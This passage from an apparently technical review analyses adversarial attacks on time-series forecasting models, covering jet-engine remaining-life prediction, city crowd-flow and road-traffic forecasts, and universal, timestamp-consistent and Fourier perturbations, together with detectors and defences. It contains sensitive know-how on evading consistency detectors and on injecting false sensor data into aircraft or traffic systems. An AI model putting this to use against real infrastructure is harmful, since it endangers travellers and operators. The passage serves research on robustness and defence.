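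The following table converts the iterated attack's increases into cycles and adds the results when Mode and Hoque computed the perturbation on another network.

| Network under attack | No attack | Computed on the same network | Computed on the CNN | Computed on the LSTM | Computed on the GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.92 | about 39 | – | 31.13 | 30.45 |
| LSTM | 5.83 | about 32 | 28.45 | – | 19.52 |
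| GRU | 5.77 | about 32 | 24.12 | 18.65 | – |

Perturbations from the CNN transferred best. Attacks transferred between the LSTM and the GRU caused only about half as much extra error as direct attacks.

The percentage increases are large partly because Mode and Hoque tested the attacks only on the 37 test engines with at least 150 recorded cycles. They chose these engines because longer records help the models forecast more accurately. *Spatio-temporal Attention-based Hidden Physics-informed Neural Network for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2024) lists seven models from 2023 and 2024 with errors between 11.0 and 13.6 cycles on FD001, about twice the LSTM's and GRU's errors here. Adding 26 cycles to an error of 5.77 raises it by about 450%, while adding 26 cycles to an error of 13 would raise it by 200%.

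These attacks are designed to cause large errors in either direction, so they raise some forecasts and lower others. The CNN's forecast for one engine rose from 125 to 176 under the one-step attack and to 250 under the iterated one. Its forecast for another engine fell from 132 to 97 and 78, respectively. Mode and Hoque report the increases as 14% and 20%, but their figures work out to 41% and 100%.

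Like the standard attack objective, the computation uses the true outcome, here the remaining life, which nobody knows while the engine is still running.

### One perturbation for all engines

Basak and colleagues believe they were the first to study universal perturbations for time-series regression. The earlier attacks on share-price models don't contradict this, since those models output classes. Four of the five researchers had already tested universal attacks on time-series classifiers. Their algorithm follows the original method for images, but replaces the boundary between two labels with the 10% threshold. For each window $x_i$ that the perturbation $v$ doesn't yet fool, it searches along the gradient of the loss for the smallest extra change that raises the forecast above $1.1\,y_i$, where $y_i$ is the true remaining life. It keeps every entry of $v$ within $\pm 0.01$ and stops when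 $v$ fools 99% of the windows or after three passes.

The gradient of the loss points towards higher forecasts only if the current forecast is already too high. If the forecast is too low, the gradient points towards even lower ones, so the search has to move against the gradient to raise the forecast. The published description of the algorithm leaves out how it handles this case.

The algorithm needs the true remaining life only to compute $v$ before the attack, so the attacker can take it from engines that have already failed. Basak and colleagues don't specify which engines they used to compute $v$, so some of the test windows may have been among the data used.

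These are the reported results with a limit of 0.01, or 1% of each sensor's range. The fourth column shows the share of the remaining windows that the attack fooled, assuming it brought no overlong forecast back below the threshold.

| Network under attack | Perturbation computed on | Forecasts over 10% too long | Other windows fooled | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no attack | 28.41% | – | 14.66% |
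| LSTM | LSTM | 86.86% | 82% | 48.33% |
| LSTM | GRU | 85.05% | 79% | 46.69% |
| GRU | no attack | 20.87% | – | 13.63% |
| GRU | GRU | 81.50% | 77% | 43.88% |
| GRU | LSTM | 81.27% | 76% | 44.15% |

The perturbation remained almost as effective when Basak and colleagues transferred it between the two networks. As in the share-price study, the networks share their inputs and training data, so the architecture is all the attacker doesn't know.

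Basak and colleagues also varied the limit on perturbation size on a logarithmic scale. Very small perturbations barely changed the forecasts. Larger ones increased both the fooling rate and the percentage error, with similar curves for the two networks. The perturbations eventually became visible in plots of the sensor data, so they chose a limit of 0.01 as a compromise.

FD001 is well suited to a universal attack because all its engines develop the same fault under the same operating condition. A change that makes one engine look healthier probably does the same for the others. FD002 and FD004 each contain six operating conditions, and the most influential sensors might differ from one condition to another, as in the example with several regimes.

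Preprocessing could add to the difficulty. For FD004, *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) groups the data by operating condition and standardises each sensor within each group. If an attacker adds the same amount to the raw readings in every condition, the model receives a different perturbation in each one. Basak and colleagues test only the FD001 subset.

### What prevents a direct comparison

*Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning* (Zhou, Canady and colleagues, 2020) includes an input-specific attack with limits between those of the other two studies. It also uses FD001, but with a different LSTM.

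| | Mode and Hoque | Zhou and colleagues | Basak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | new for each window | new for each window | one for all windows |
| Size limit | 0.3 in the main tests | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.01 in the main test |
| Networks | CNN, LSTM, GRU | another LSTM | Mode and Hoque's LSTM and GRU |
| Window | 80 or 100 cycles | 50 cycles | 80 cycles |
| Aim | any large error | any large error, longer forecasts or shorter forecasts | longer forecasts |
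| Error measure | RMSE on 37 engines | mean absolute error | percentage error and share over the threshold |

Mode and Hoque's size limit is 30 times that of Basak and colleagues, so the two papers' transfer results aren't comparable either. The universal perturbation may have transferred better because a pattern that works on every window can't depend on one network's quirks. Its much smaller size may also have helped, if the two networks respond more similarly to small changes.

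The missing experiment would run the iterated attack on the LSTM and GRU with a limit of 0.01, aim for longer forecasts, and score it on the same windows as the universal attack. Its fooling rate can't go above 100%, so it could exceed the universal attack's rate by at most 13 percentage points for the LSTM and 18.5 for the GRU. The input-specific attack could have a larger advantage in average error, which has no such ceiling. The experiment should also include random noise of the same size, which neither study tests. Mode and Hoque reported earlier that even very small random sensor noise can badly distort these forecasts.

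The results of Zhou and colleagues give a rough idea of how much an attacker gains by choosing a separate direction for each window. Their attacker takes 50 gradient steps and may change the sensor readings but not the operating settings. The table shows the average absolute error in cycles.

| Size limit | Largest error in either direction | Longest forecast | Shortest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
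| No attack | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| 0.02 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| 0.10 | 73.1 | 75.3 | 58.2 |

At 0.02, always pushing the forecast up increased the error almost as much as choosing the direction separately for each window. At 0.10 it increased the error more, so the per-window search must have missed perturbations that cause larger errors. Having to choose one direction for all engines would therefore weaken a universal attack on this model only slightly.

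Zhou and colleagues also trained the model on data with random noise, hoping to make it more robust, but it became more vulnerable. At a limit of 0.02, the attack for longer forecasts produced an average error of 74.1 cycles instead of 45.9. A better defence was to delete some readings at random, reconstruct them with a second network and repeat the forecast several times. Combined with the noise training, this reduced the error to between 19.5 and 22.6 cycles, though it also made most forecasts on clean data worse.

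*DODEM* (2023) evaluates another defence on the NASA engine data, but no later universal attack on these forecasts seems to have appeared. Su and colleagues wrote in 2026 that attacks on forecasting models still compute a separate perturbation for each input, but this overlooks the work of Basak and colleagues. The choice of network has dated less than the attacks, as *Predictive Maintenance* still uses an LSTM, with an error of 13.28 cycles on FD001.

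### Do universal attacks suit real-time use better?

Basak and colleagues consider universal attacks the greater threat because an input-specific attacker needs substantial computing power and continuous access to the sensor data. The need for computing power is a weak argument for jet engines. The model receives one new row of data per cycle, and *AdversarialAttack PHM*, the page for Mode and Hoque's code, equates a cycle with an hour of operation. The iterated attack needs 100 gradient calculations on a network with three or four hidden layers. Neither study reports computing times, but an ordinary computer should finish these calculations in seconds.

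Data that arrives more often doesn't necessarily rule out an input-specific attack either. Tokgoz and colleagues tested such attacks on electricity readings taken every minute, but they simulated the stream from recorded data and don't report how long each perturbation took to compute.

The attacker's hardware may matter more than the time available. Mode and Hoque imagine a device that records sensor data and injects false values through the CAN bus, the network that links an aircraft's electronic systems. An input-specific attack requires the device to run a copy of the forecasting model or send the data to a computer that does, while a universal attack only requires it to store 1,120 numbers and add them to the readings.

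Both universal and input-specific attacks need continuous access to the data path, because the attacker's device has to intercept each digital reading to add a perturbation to it. A universal attacker does not need to analyse the readings or keep a history of them, but still has to alter them for as long as the attack lasts. Only a physical disturbance at the sensor, such as heating a temperature probe, would add an offset without reading the data.

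The moving window makes the universal attack even harder. The perturbation contains a separate change for each of the window's 80 positions, so the attacker would have to rewrite the whole stored window for each new forecast. This takes more access than falsifying each reading once as it arrives. A constant offset for each sensor would avoid the rewriting, because a reading would need the same change in every position, and would reduce the perturbation to 14 numbers. Basak and colleagues don't test how much of the attack's effect such an offset would keep.

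## City crowd-flow and road-traffic forecasts

In *Consistent Valid Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attack against Crowd-flow Prediction Models*, Ali, Butt and colleagues (2023) use a constant offset to attack forecasts of movement through a city. Basak and colleagues did not test a constant offset on the jet engines. City data come from hundreds of places at once, so an attacker also has to decide which places' data to alter.

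### A grid of arrivals and departures

The TaxiBJ data come from GPS devices in Beijing taxis and cover the city in a 32-by-32 grid of cells, each about a kilometre across. For every half-hour, each cell has an inflow count of devices that entered from nearby cells and an outflow count of devices that left for nearby cells. In most tests, the model uses the counts from the latest six half-hours (12,288 numbers) to forecast the 2,048 counts for the next half-hour.

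Ali and colleagues divide each device count by 1,000 and cap the result at 1. A limit of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the largest in their main tests, therefore lets an attacker change a count by up to 100.

The attacked models are an MLP, a convolutional network called STResnet, and TGCN, which treats the cells as nodes of a graph and passes information between neighbours. STResnet forecasts best on clean data. All the attacks are white-box and targeted. The attacker chooses a false crowd pattern, and the loss is the squared distance between the forecast and that pattern. A lower loss therefore means a stronger attack, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly states the reverse.

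### Two checks that ordinary attacks fail

A device that enters one cell must have left another. If a cell records five arrivals while all the cells around it record only three departures, two devices have come from nowhere. Ali and colleagues call an input valid if this never happens. With $A(c)$ for the 24 other cells in the five-by-five block around cell $c$, they require

$$\mathrm{in}(c) \le \sum_{c' \in A(c)} \mathrm{out}(c'), \qquad \mathrm{out}(c) \le \sum_{c' \in A(c)} \mathrm{in}(c').$$

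These are inequalities because a device that leaves a neighbouring cell may go somewhere else.

Their other requirement is consistency, meaning that the counts for ten o'clock must be the same in all six successive windows that contain them. The detector, CaV-detect, stores past inputs, compares the current one with them, and rejects it if it fails either check. It also rejects up to 0.5% of clean inputs.

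CaV-detect caught every input produced by three standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), its iterated version, and projected gradient descent (PGD). The consistency check alone caught them all, because these attacks compute a new perturbation for each window and so give the same half-hour different false counts in different windows. The validity check missed some of the smaller perturbations.

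The validity check as published is more lenient than the two inequalities, because it adds the two excesses together and rejects the input only if the sum is positive. Suppose 30 devices enter a cell whose neighbours record 20 departures, while 5 devices leave it and the neighbours record 40 arrivals. The inflow is 10 above its limit and the outflow is 35 below its limit, so the sum is −25 and the input passes.

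### Deriving departures from arrivals

Ali and colleagues designed their own attack, CVPR, to satisfy both requirements from the start. It searches only for changes to the inflows and calculates the outflow changes from them:

1. Choose a change $\delta_{\mathrm{in}}(c)$ to the inflow of each cell.
2. Divide that change among the cell's 24 neighbours, using shares that add up to 1.
3. Change each neighbour's outflow by its share, and add up the shares that a cell supplies to all its neighbours.
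4. Add the resulting inflow and outflow changes to every half-hour in the window.
5. Adjust the inflow changes and the shares by a gradient-sign step towards the target, then repeat, 500 times in the main tests.

If $w(c', c)$ is the share of cell $c'$'s extra arrivals that come from cell $c$, the outflow change is

$$\delta_{\mathrm{out}}(c) = \sum_{c' \in A(c)} w(c', c)\, \delta_{\mathrm{in}}(c').$$

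For example, an attacker who adds 12 arrivals to cell A might draw half of them from B, a third from C and a sixth from D. The outflows of B, C and D then rise by 6, 4 and 2.

If the attacker only adds devices, this method keeps a valid input valid, because all the extra arrivals have matching departures nearby. Validity is no longer guaranteed if the attacker can also remove devices. Removing arrivals from one cell lowers its neighbours' outflows, and those departures may have been needed to account for arrivals in a third cell. In practice, more than 99.7% of CVPR's inputs passed CaV-detect.

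The published algorithm limits the inflow changes to the budget $\epsilon$ but doesn't apply the limit again to the outflow changes. If all 24 neighbours drew their extra arrivals from the same cell, that cell's outflow could rise by $24\epsilon$. Some of CVPR's strength may therefore come from making larger changes than competing attacks could.

### Does the universal perturbation cost effect?

Ali and colleagues chose a universal perturbation because it satisfies the consistency check automatically. If the attacker adds the same amount to every half-hour, a count has the same false value in every window that contains it. They compare four kinds of attacker, all of whom know the model.

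| Attacker | Change over time | Inputs that pass both checks | Effect on the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, ignores the checks | varies | 0% | PGD is the strongest attack |
| Standard attack with a penalty for failing either check | varies | not reported | no considerable change |
| Standard attack with a penalty for invalid inputs only | constant | mostly 80% to 100% | weaker than CVPR in most tests |
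| CVPR | constant | over 99.7% | weakest when checks are ignored, strongest among attacks adapted to them |

One exception in the third row is FGSM, whose inputs all failed the checks on TGCN and STResnet at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

Most of the losses appear only in graphs, but Ali and colleagues give approximate figures for STResnet at $\epsilon = 0.1$. CVPR and the adapted PGD attack both reached a loss of about 100, while the other two adapted attacks stayed as high as 145. These losses are too large to be averages of values between 0 and 1. If they are sums over all 2,048 outputs, a loss of 100 means the forecast typically missed the attacker's target by about 220 devices per count.

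When nobody checks the data, PGD comes closer to the target than CVPR does. The results don't show how much of this gap comes from CVPR keeping its perturbation constant and how much from keeping it valid. A PGD attack with a constant perturbation and no validity penalty would separate the two effects.

With the checks in place, the constant perturbation outperformed the attacker who could vary the changes, who achieved almost nothing. This was a failure of the search, because that attacker could also have chosen a constant perturbation. The penalty for failing a check has a weight of $10^{10}$, so in a method that uses only the gradient's sign, it determines the direction of every step where its gradient is nonzero. The consistency penalty applies to even the smallest mismatch between windows and so blocks almost every move, while the validity penalty is zero until an input becomes invalid,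 which leaves room to search.

It is also unclear how universal the perturbation is. Ali and colleagues describe it as constant for all data, but their algorithm takes a single window as input. If they computed a new constant for each window, consecutive windows would be inconsistent and the consistency check should have rejected them, but it never did. They don't describe a separate sample for computing the perturbation, so we can't tell from the results how well it works on unseen days.

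An attacker who suddenly adds even a constant perturbation to all six half-hours in the input window contradicts five sets of counts that the detector has already stored. To avoid this, the attacker has to alter only new counts as they arrive, and the perturbation then takes two and a half hours to fill the window.

### What the attacker would have to do in the street

Standard perturbations often lower the counts, but an attacker without access to the data system can't remove other people's devices. Ali and colleagues therefore allow only additions in a physical attack. The attacker places devices in the city and moves them so that the system records the desired counts. A perturbation that varied over time would require different numbers of devices in each cell every half-hour, and Ali and colleagues argue that a constant one avoids this.

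It avoids only part of the problem, because the counts record movement and a parked device adds nothing to an inflow. If 12 devices enter cell A from its neighbours every half-hour, A holds 120 extra devices after five hours, and the neighbours need new ones. Driving the devices back would change the perturbation by adding departures from A and arrivals at the neighbouring cells. The attacker could instead switch the devices off, carry them back and switch them on again. A perturbation that gave every cell as many extra arrivals as departures would let the same devices circulate, but CVPR doesn't require this.

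Ali and colleagues tested budgets of up to 15,000 devices, with only 20 queries to the model. If each device crosses one cell boundary per half-hour, 10,000 devices add fewer than ten arrivals per cell on average, a tenth of the largest digital budget. With small budgets, the PGD attack came closer to the target than the CVPR attack, but CaV-detect caught more of PGD's inputs.

They conclude that a physical attack would take an impractically large number of devices. The arithmetic supports this, but their comparison of losses does not, because they report lower losses for the physical attacks than for the digital ones. By their own objective, a lower loss would mean a stronger attack.

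The models also limit what a targeted attack can achieve. When Ali and colleagues let PGD change every count freely, none of the three networks could reproduce either of two chosen crowd patterns exactly, and the MLP gave similar forecasts for both.

Faking traffic on one street is much easier. In *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021) describe how a German artist made Google Maps show an empty street as congested by pulling a handcart with 99 smartphones running the app. He needed no gradients or knowledge of the model.

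### Choosing which road sensors to alter

Attacks on road-traffic forecasts usually limit how many locations the attacker can alter. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) let the attacker alter 10% of the road sensors in a network. Their main test uses PEMS-BAY, a dataset of traffic speeds recorded every five minutes by 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. The model, Graph WaveNet, uses the past hour of data from all sensors to forecast the next hour.

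The attacker knows the model and the readings but not the future, and proceeds as follows:

1. Use the model's own forecast in place of the true outcome, with a little random noise to avoid a zero gradient at the start.
2. Calculate how the loss changes with each sensor's readings while perturbing the data for a few steps.
3. Average these gradients over a batch of 64 windows.
4. Set negative averages to zero and combine the rest into one score per sensor.
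5. Alter the highest-scoring sensors, with new values for each window.

With $X_i$ for the readings of sensor $i$ and $L_b$ for the loss on window $b$, the score is

$$M_i = \Big\| \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{64}\sum_{b=1}^{64} \frac{\partial L_b}{\partial X_i}\Big) \Big\|_2.$$

The chosen set of sensors depends only loosely on the current traffic, although Liu, Liu and Jiang call it time-dependent. *Alleviating Performance Disparity in Adversarial Spatiotemporal Graph Learning Under Zero-Inflated Distribution* (Bai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) restates the rule as taking the top-scoring sensors within a batch, so all 64 windows share one set. If the windows are consecutive, a batch covers more than five hours, and an attacker on a live feed would have to choose the sensors before most of those readings existed.

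The score can also miss influential sensors. If a sensor's gradient is positive in some windows and negative in others, as in the example of two regimes, the values cancel in the average, even though the attack could exploit that sensor in every window by choosing the sign of the perturbation. The formula also discards negative averages, so it ignores readings that do damage when the attacker lowers them.

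### The bound on the damage

Liu, Liu and Jiang prove an upper limit on how far an attack can move the network's output. For a network with $L$ layers, let $Z$ be its clean output and $Z'$ its output under attack. Then

$$\|Z - Z'\|_2^2 \le (\lambda \beta C)^{2L}\, \epsilon^2\, \eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is the number of altered sensors, $\epsilon$ the size limit, and $C$ the largest number of neighbours any sensor has in the graph. The constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$ limit how much the weights and the activation function can amplify a signal. After taking the square root, doubling $\epsilon$ doubles the limit on the change, while doubling $\eta$ raises it by 41%. In a two-layer network, doubling $C$ quadruples the limit.

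The bound contains the largest degree in the whole graph, so it is the same whichever sensors the attacker picks and can't guide the choice. In the bound, $\epsilon$ limits each sensor's whole perturbation, but in the experiments it limits each reading separately. This adds a factor of 12 on the right-hand side for the 12 readings in the window.

### How much the choice is worth

Altering the readings from 10% of the sensors raised the mean absolute error on PEMS-BAY from 1.975 to 6.1329 miles per hour, averaged over the whole network. Liu, Liu and Jiang report this as a 67.8% degradation because they divide the increase by the error under attack. Relative to the clean error, the increase is 211%. The perturbations are large, since each reading may change by up to half of the normalised speed range.

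The following results separate the choice of sensors from the choice of values.

| Sensors altered | Values | Mean absolute error (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1.975 |
| highest scores | computed for the altered sensors | 6.1329 |
| random | computed for the altered sensors | 5.9024 |
| highest scores | ordinary PGD | 4.5969 |

Attacking random sensors raised the error 94% as much as attacking the highest-scoring ones. When the attacker also knew the true outcome, attacking the highest-scoring sensors gave an error of 6.47, compared with about 6.15 to 6.17 for sensors chosen at random or by their position in the road network. Knowing the traffic therefore helped the attacker little in choosing sensors, and how the attacker computed the values mattered far more.

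The advantage varied between models and cities. On STGCN, another graph network, ordinary PGD on sensors ranked by PageRank, a measure of importance in a network, raised the error to 9.61, compared with 9.34 for the full method. On MTGNN, the full method raised the error to 14.96, while no alternative exceeded 6. Those alternatives also used ordinary values, so the scores can't explain the whole difference. For the Los Angeles sensors in the METR-LA data, every attack raised the error on Graph WaveNet only from 6.35 to between 7.7 and 7.9.

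Bai and colleagues found another weakness of gradient scores in crime and accident forecasts, where most observations are zero. The few non-zero cases tend to have smaller top gradients, so selecting by gradient favours ordinary places. Adversarial training with these attacks made the models disproportionately worse at recognising the rare events.

An attacker who could reach every sensor might make much smaller changes. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models* (Poudel and Li, 2021) considers an attacker who uses a substitute model and may alter the readings of all 150 sensors by a fifth of a standard deviation. The attack raised the error of one graph network by 54%, but that of a linear regression by less than 3%. A forecast that averaged earlier weeks didn't change, because it ignores current readings. Both simple methods were less accurate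 than the graph network on clean data.

### Fixed places and fixed values

An attack that alters 10% of the sensors in each window may require access to many more, because if the chosen set changes from batch to batch, the attacker has to control every sensor that could be chosen. Liu, Liu and Jiang don't report how much their sets overlap. With a fixed set, the attacker would have to break into only about 32 sensors, and only once. The strong results for random sensors suggest that a fixed set would be almost as effective, as long as the attacker still computes new values for each window.

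Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021), in *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, perturb a single sensor, which stays the same for every input window. To choose it, they first compute a universal perturbation for the whole network, then apply only one sensor's part of it at a time and count how many forecasts are wrong by more than 5 km/h. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and improves candidate solutions, searches for the sensor with the highest count. They then discard the universal values and compute new ones for that sensor in each window.

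The attacker doesn't need to know the future traffic. If a road is currently slower than average, the target is the highest speed in the data; otherwise it is the lowest. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun report that changes limited to 15 km/h cause an accuracy loss of at least 15% and severe errors at about 10% of the sensors.

| Attack | Places | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | fixed, up to the whole city | fixed |
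| Liu, Liu and Jiang | 10% of sensors, chosen for each batch | new for each window |
| Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun | one fixed sensor | new for each window |

None of the three fixes both a small set of places and the values. An attacker with such a perturbation could program a few sensors once without having to observe the traffic afterwards. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun write that a universal perturbation works only if it alters all sensors, but they computed theirs for the whole network and then cut it down to one sensor. A perturbation computed specifically for the chosen sensors could do better. The 2022 results support this if the ordinary PGD values in that test were also computed for all sensors, because values computed for the altered sensors raised the error from 4.60 to 6.13.

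### A false traffic jam on five sensors

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the crowd-flow attack, but *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, 2026) re-examines the attacks on road sensors. Zhang argues that controlling a large share of a city's sensors is implausible, and that a real attacker would want to mislead drivers on one route rather than raise a citywide average. The attacker in the paper targets a corridor of five connected sensors.

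Gradient scores again gave no consistent advantage with so few sensors. Zhang compared four ways of choosing which sensors to attack, on two models and two datasets. Choosing the sensors with the most neighbours, which an attacker can count on a public road map, caused the largest error in three of the four cases. Choosing sensors at random caused the largest error in the fourth.

Zhang's main attack replaces the usual size limit with a requirement that the false data look like real congestion. It pushes the forecast towards a jam and penalises readings that change abruptly or differ from those of neighbouring sensors. On PEMS-BAY, it raised Graph WaveNet's error on the corridor to 41.1 mph, compared with 6.1 for an attack with a size limit and 1.9 on clean data. Some of the difference between the two attacks arises because Zhang's can make larger changes and also alter the sensors next to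 the corridor. It barely changed the error across the whole network.

In one example, the attack lowered the reported speed from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, and the model forecast a jam at 31 mph when the true speed was 68.1 mph. A model trained on this kind of attack still forecast 53.9 mph, which would add 26% to the estimated travel time and might send drivers on a detour. Zhang computes the false readings from the current traffic and doesn't test whether a single slowdown prepared in advance would work at any hour.

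His defence resembles the validity check for crowd flows. A detector compares each sensor with its neighbours upstream and downstream, checks for unnatural changes over time, and passes its findings to the forecasting model. In the example, this kept the forecast at 60.3 mph. The detector flagged between 62% and 100% of attacks and none of the slowest quarter of genuine traffic. Across five models and three datasets, the defence reduced the error more than adversarial training did in 13 of 15 cases, even though the attacker knew the detector and could compute gradients through it.

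## Attacks that must stay consistent as the input window moves

The consistency check that caught every standard attack on the Beijing crowd-flow forecasts works because each reading appears in many overlapping windows. An attacker who falsifies a reading once, at the sensor or in the database, puts the same false value in all of them. A perturbation is timestamp-consistent if it gives each reading the same value in every window that contains it. The universal perturbations for share prices and jet engines are not timestamp-consistent.

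### Why a fixed pattern becomes a constant offset

Let $d = (d_1, \dots, d_L)$ be a universal perturbation for a window of $L$ readings, where $d_l$ is the change at position $l$. The reading $z_{n+l}$ stands at position $l+1$ in window $n$. One step later, in window $n+1$, it stands at position $l$. The first window gives it the false value $z_{n+l} + d_{l+1}$ and the second gives it $z_{n+l} + d_l$. These agree only if

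$$d_l = d_{l+1} \quad \text{for } l = 1, \dots, L-1.$$

All the entries must therefore be equal. With several variables, the same argument applies to each one, so the pattern is one constant offset per variable.

A universal perturbation that is sparse in time can't stay consistent as the input window moves. If it leaves a variable unchanged at one position, it has to leave that variable unchanged at every position. A pattern that alters only the newest reading, for example, would require that reading to return to its true value one step later. The perturbation can still be sparse across variables, since an attacker can add a constant offset to one sensor and leave the others alone.

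Restricting an attack to a constant offset can weaken it. For the linear forecaster from the worked example, with weights 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the best unrestricted pattern, (1, 1, −1, 1), raises every forecast by 1.2. A constant offset of 1 raises every forecast by the sum of the weights, which is 0.8. A model that reads only the differences between successive values ignores a constant offset, and the share-price networks come close to ignoring it too.

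The restriction loosens when the model forecasts less often. If it forecasts every $s$ steps, a reading moves $s$ positions between windows, so the pattern only has to repeat every $s$ positions ($d_l = d_{l+s}$). If a utility forecasts once a day from a week of hourly data, the attacker can choose 24 values freely instead of one. If $s$ is at least $L$, the windows don't overlap and any pattern is consistent.

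A constant offset can also be hard to notice once it is in place. The detector in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* compares each arriving value with the average of the model's earlier forecasts of that value. When an offset of 1 begins, the first false reading differs from its forecast by an extra 1. Once the offset fills the linear forecaster's window, the forecasts are 0.8 higher too, so the extra difference is only 0.2.

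### Four ways to keep an attack working

An attacker can accept the restriction and add a constant offset to a few variables, as the crowd-flow attack does with the arrivals and departures in each cell. The attacker doesn't have to time the offset or compute anything further, but the attack works only if the model responds to the level of those variables.

If a single decision matters, such as a bid that a power company submits at noon, the attacker can use any pattern once. The attacker falsifies the last $L$ readings before that decision as they arrive, so the pattern is complete when the model makes the forecast. The windows before and after it contain the same false readings in the wrong positions. For the linear forecaster and the pattern (1, 1, −1, 1), the shifts in seven consecutive forecasts are

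$$0.1, \quad -0.1, \quad 0, \quad 1.2, \quad 0.1, \quad -0.3, \quad 0.6.$$

Only the fourth forecast receives the full effect. A pattern that is sparse in time can work here too, because the attacker doesn't need to repeat it in the next window.

An attacker inside the software that runs the model, such as the malware Luszczynski describes, can rewrite each request separately. With this access, any universal pattern works on every forecast, but a consistency check like the one for crowd flows would expose it.

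The attacker's remaining option is a pattern that still works when it shifts. Suppose the attacker adds 1, 1, −1, −1 to successive readings and keeps repeating this loop. Each reading has the same false value in every window, but successive windows start at different points in the loop. The linear forecaster's output changes by 1.0, 0.6, −1.0 and −0.6 in turn. If the clean errors are as before, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.68, compared with 1.64 for a constant offset and 2.44 for the unrestricted pattern.

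On average, a loop can't push a linear model's forecasts further in one direction than a constant offset can. The average shift over a full cycle equals the sum of the model's weights times the loop's average value, so it can't exceed 0.8 here. The loop reduces accuracy by pushing some forecasts up and others down.

### The Universal Fourier Attack

The best-developed attack of this looped kind, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, mainly targets classifiers, not forecasting models. In *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022) sought a signal that an attacker could play continuously in the background while a victim records at unpredictable moments. They tested it on one-second recordings of ten spoken commands and on voltage measurements from 20 household devices. In both cases, a network converts the input into a spectrogram, which shows its frequencies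 over time, and classifies it.

To make the attack work from any starting point, they shift it by a random amount at each training step. The shift is easy to compute on the pattern's Fourier coefficients, which describe it as a sum of waves. For a pattern of length $T$, shifting by $t$ means multiplying coefficient $k$ by

$$e^{2\pi i k t / T}.$$

They also penalise frequencies that the original signal doesn't contain. The penalty applies when a coefficient of the attacked signal is more than twice as large as the same coefficient in the clean signal. For the last fifth of training, they compare the sizes on a logarithmic scale, so that excesses at weak frequencies count too.

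Coda and colleagues count the share of originally correct predictions that the attack changes. With the attack at a tenth of the signal's power, they obtained these rates when the recording started at different points in the loop:

| Data and model | Trained with random shifts | Trained without shifts, aligned | Trained without shifts, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, known model | about 30–37% | 35% | below 15% |
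| Speech, unknown model | about 15–20% | 13% | below 8% |

For the household devices, the shift-trained attack changed 70% to 73% of correct predictions at every starting point, both when the attacker knew the model's parameters and when the attacker knew only its architecture and training data. On speech, the shift-trained pattern was as effective, or nearly as effective, as a pattern trained for one position when both were aligned. The pattern trained for one position lost more than half of its effect when it moved.

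Limiting the attack's frequencies protected it against filtering. When a defender removed high frequencies from the speech recordings and used a classifier trained on filtered data, the attack still changed at least 32% of correct predictions. The success rates of an ordinary universal perturbation and the fast gradient sign method fell from 40% to below 20% under the strongest filters. Without filtering, the input-specific gradient method did better on the household devices, especially when the perturbation had to be small.

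The frequency-limited attack may not transfer well to other models. On a separate speech-to-text model, at a higher attack power, it succeeded on 50.5% of originally correct transcripts, compared with 48.3% for random noise of the same power. A version without the logarithmic stage of the penalty succeeded on 73.6%.

The situation would be similar for a forecaster whose window is as long as the loop, because each window would contain the whole loop, rotated by one step since the previous forecast. No study seems to have tested this. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes any wrong label, so success at every rotation would not show that a loop can push numeric forecasts in a chosen direction.

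Later attacks on forecasters also use frequencies, but for other purposes. *Fre-CW* (2025) pulls a forecast towards a chosen target by comparing both their values over time and their frequencies. *TSFAdv*, an ICML paper, measures which frequencies a model is most sensitive to and uses this to guide a search that needs only the model's outputs.

### One false value for each timestamp

Consistent perturbations don't have to repeat. They can form a series $p_t$ as irregular as the data, provided that each moment has only one value. Su and colleagues search for such a series. In window $n$, the perturbation at position $l$ is $p_{n+l-1}$, so neighbouring windows agree wherever they overlap. The series isn't universal, because its values depend on the data, but all windows share it.

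Each false value affects every forecast whose window contains it, and these forecasts may call for opposite changes. The method therefore adds up their gradients:

$$g_t = \sum_{n \,:\, z_t \in x_n} \frac{\partial}{\partial z_t} L\big(f(x_n + \delta_n),\, y_n\big),$$

where $\delta_n$ is the part of the series that falls in window $n$. With windows of 96 readings, the sum for a typical reading has 96 terms.

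In the linear forecaster, one reading passes through four windows, with weights of 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 in turn. Suppose the first two forecasts are too low by 1 and the last two are too high by 1. As the reading rises, the squared errors initially change at rates of −0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2. These rates add up to 2.0, so the attacker raises the reading, even though this makes the first forecast more accurate.

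The full algorithm works on a recorded series as follows:

1. Start with no perturbation.
2. Compute the gradient for every window once, with the current false values in place.
3. Add up all the entries that belong to the same timestamp.
4. Combine this sum with those from earlier rounds, which steadies the direction of the search.
5. Move each false value by 1% of the true reading in the direction of the combined sum's sign, and keep it within 10%.
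6. Repeat for ten rounds.

Calculating the gradients window by window takes about as much computation as an ordinary iterated attack. An earlier version that handled each timestamp separately needed about $L$ times as many gradient calculations.

The budget limits each change to 10% of the reading, so a reading of zero can't change at all. Su and colleagues don't say whether the 10% applies to the original units or to rescaled data. If the data were rescaled to average zero, the attacker could hardly alter readings near the average. The published update also multiplies the sign of the gradient by the reading instead of by its absolute value, which would move negative readings the wrong way unless the code handles them differently.

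### Results on three benchmarks

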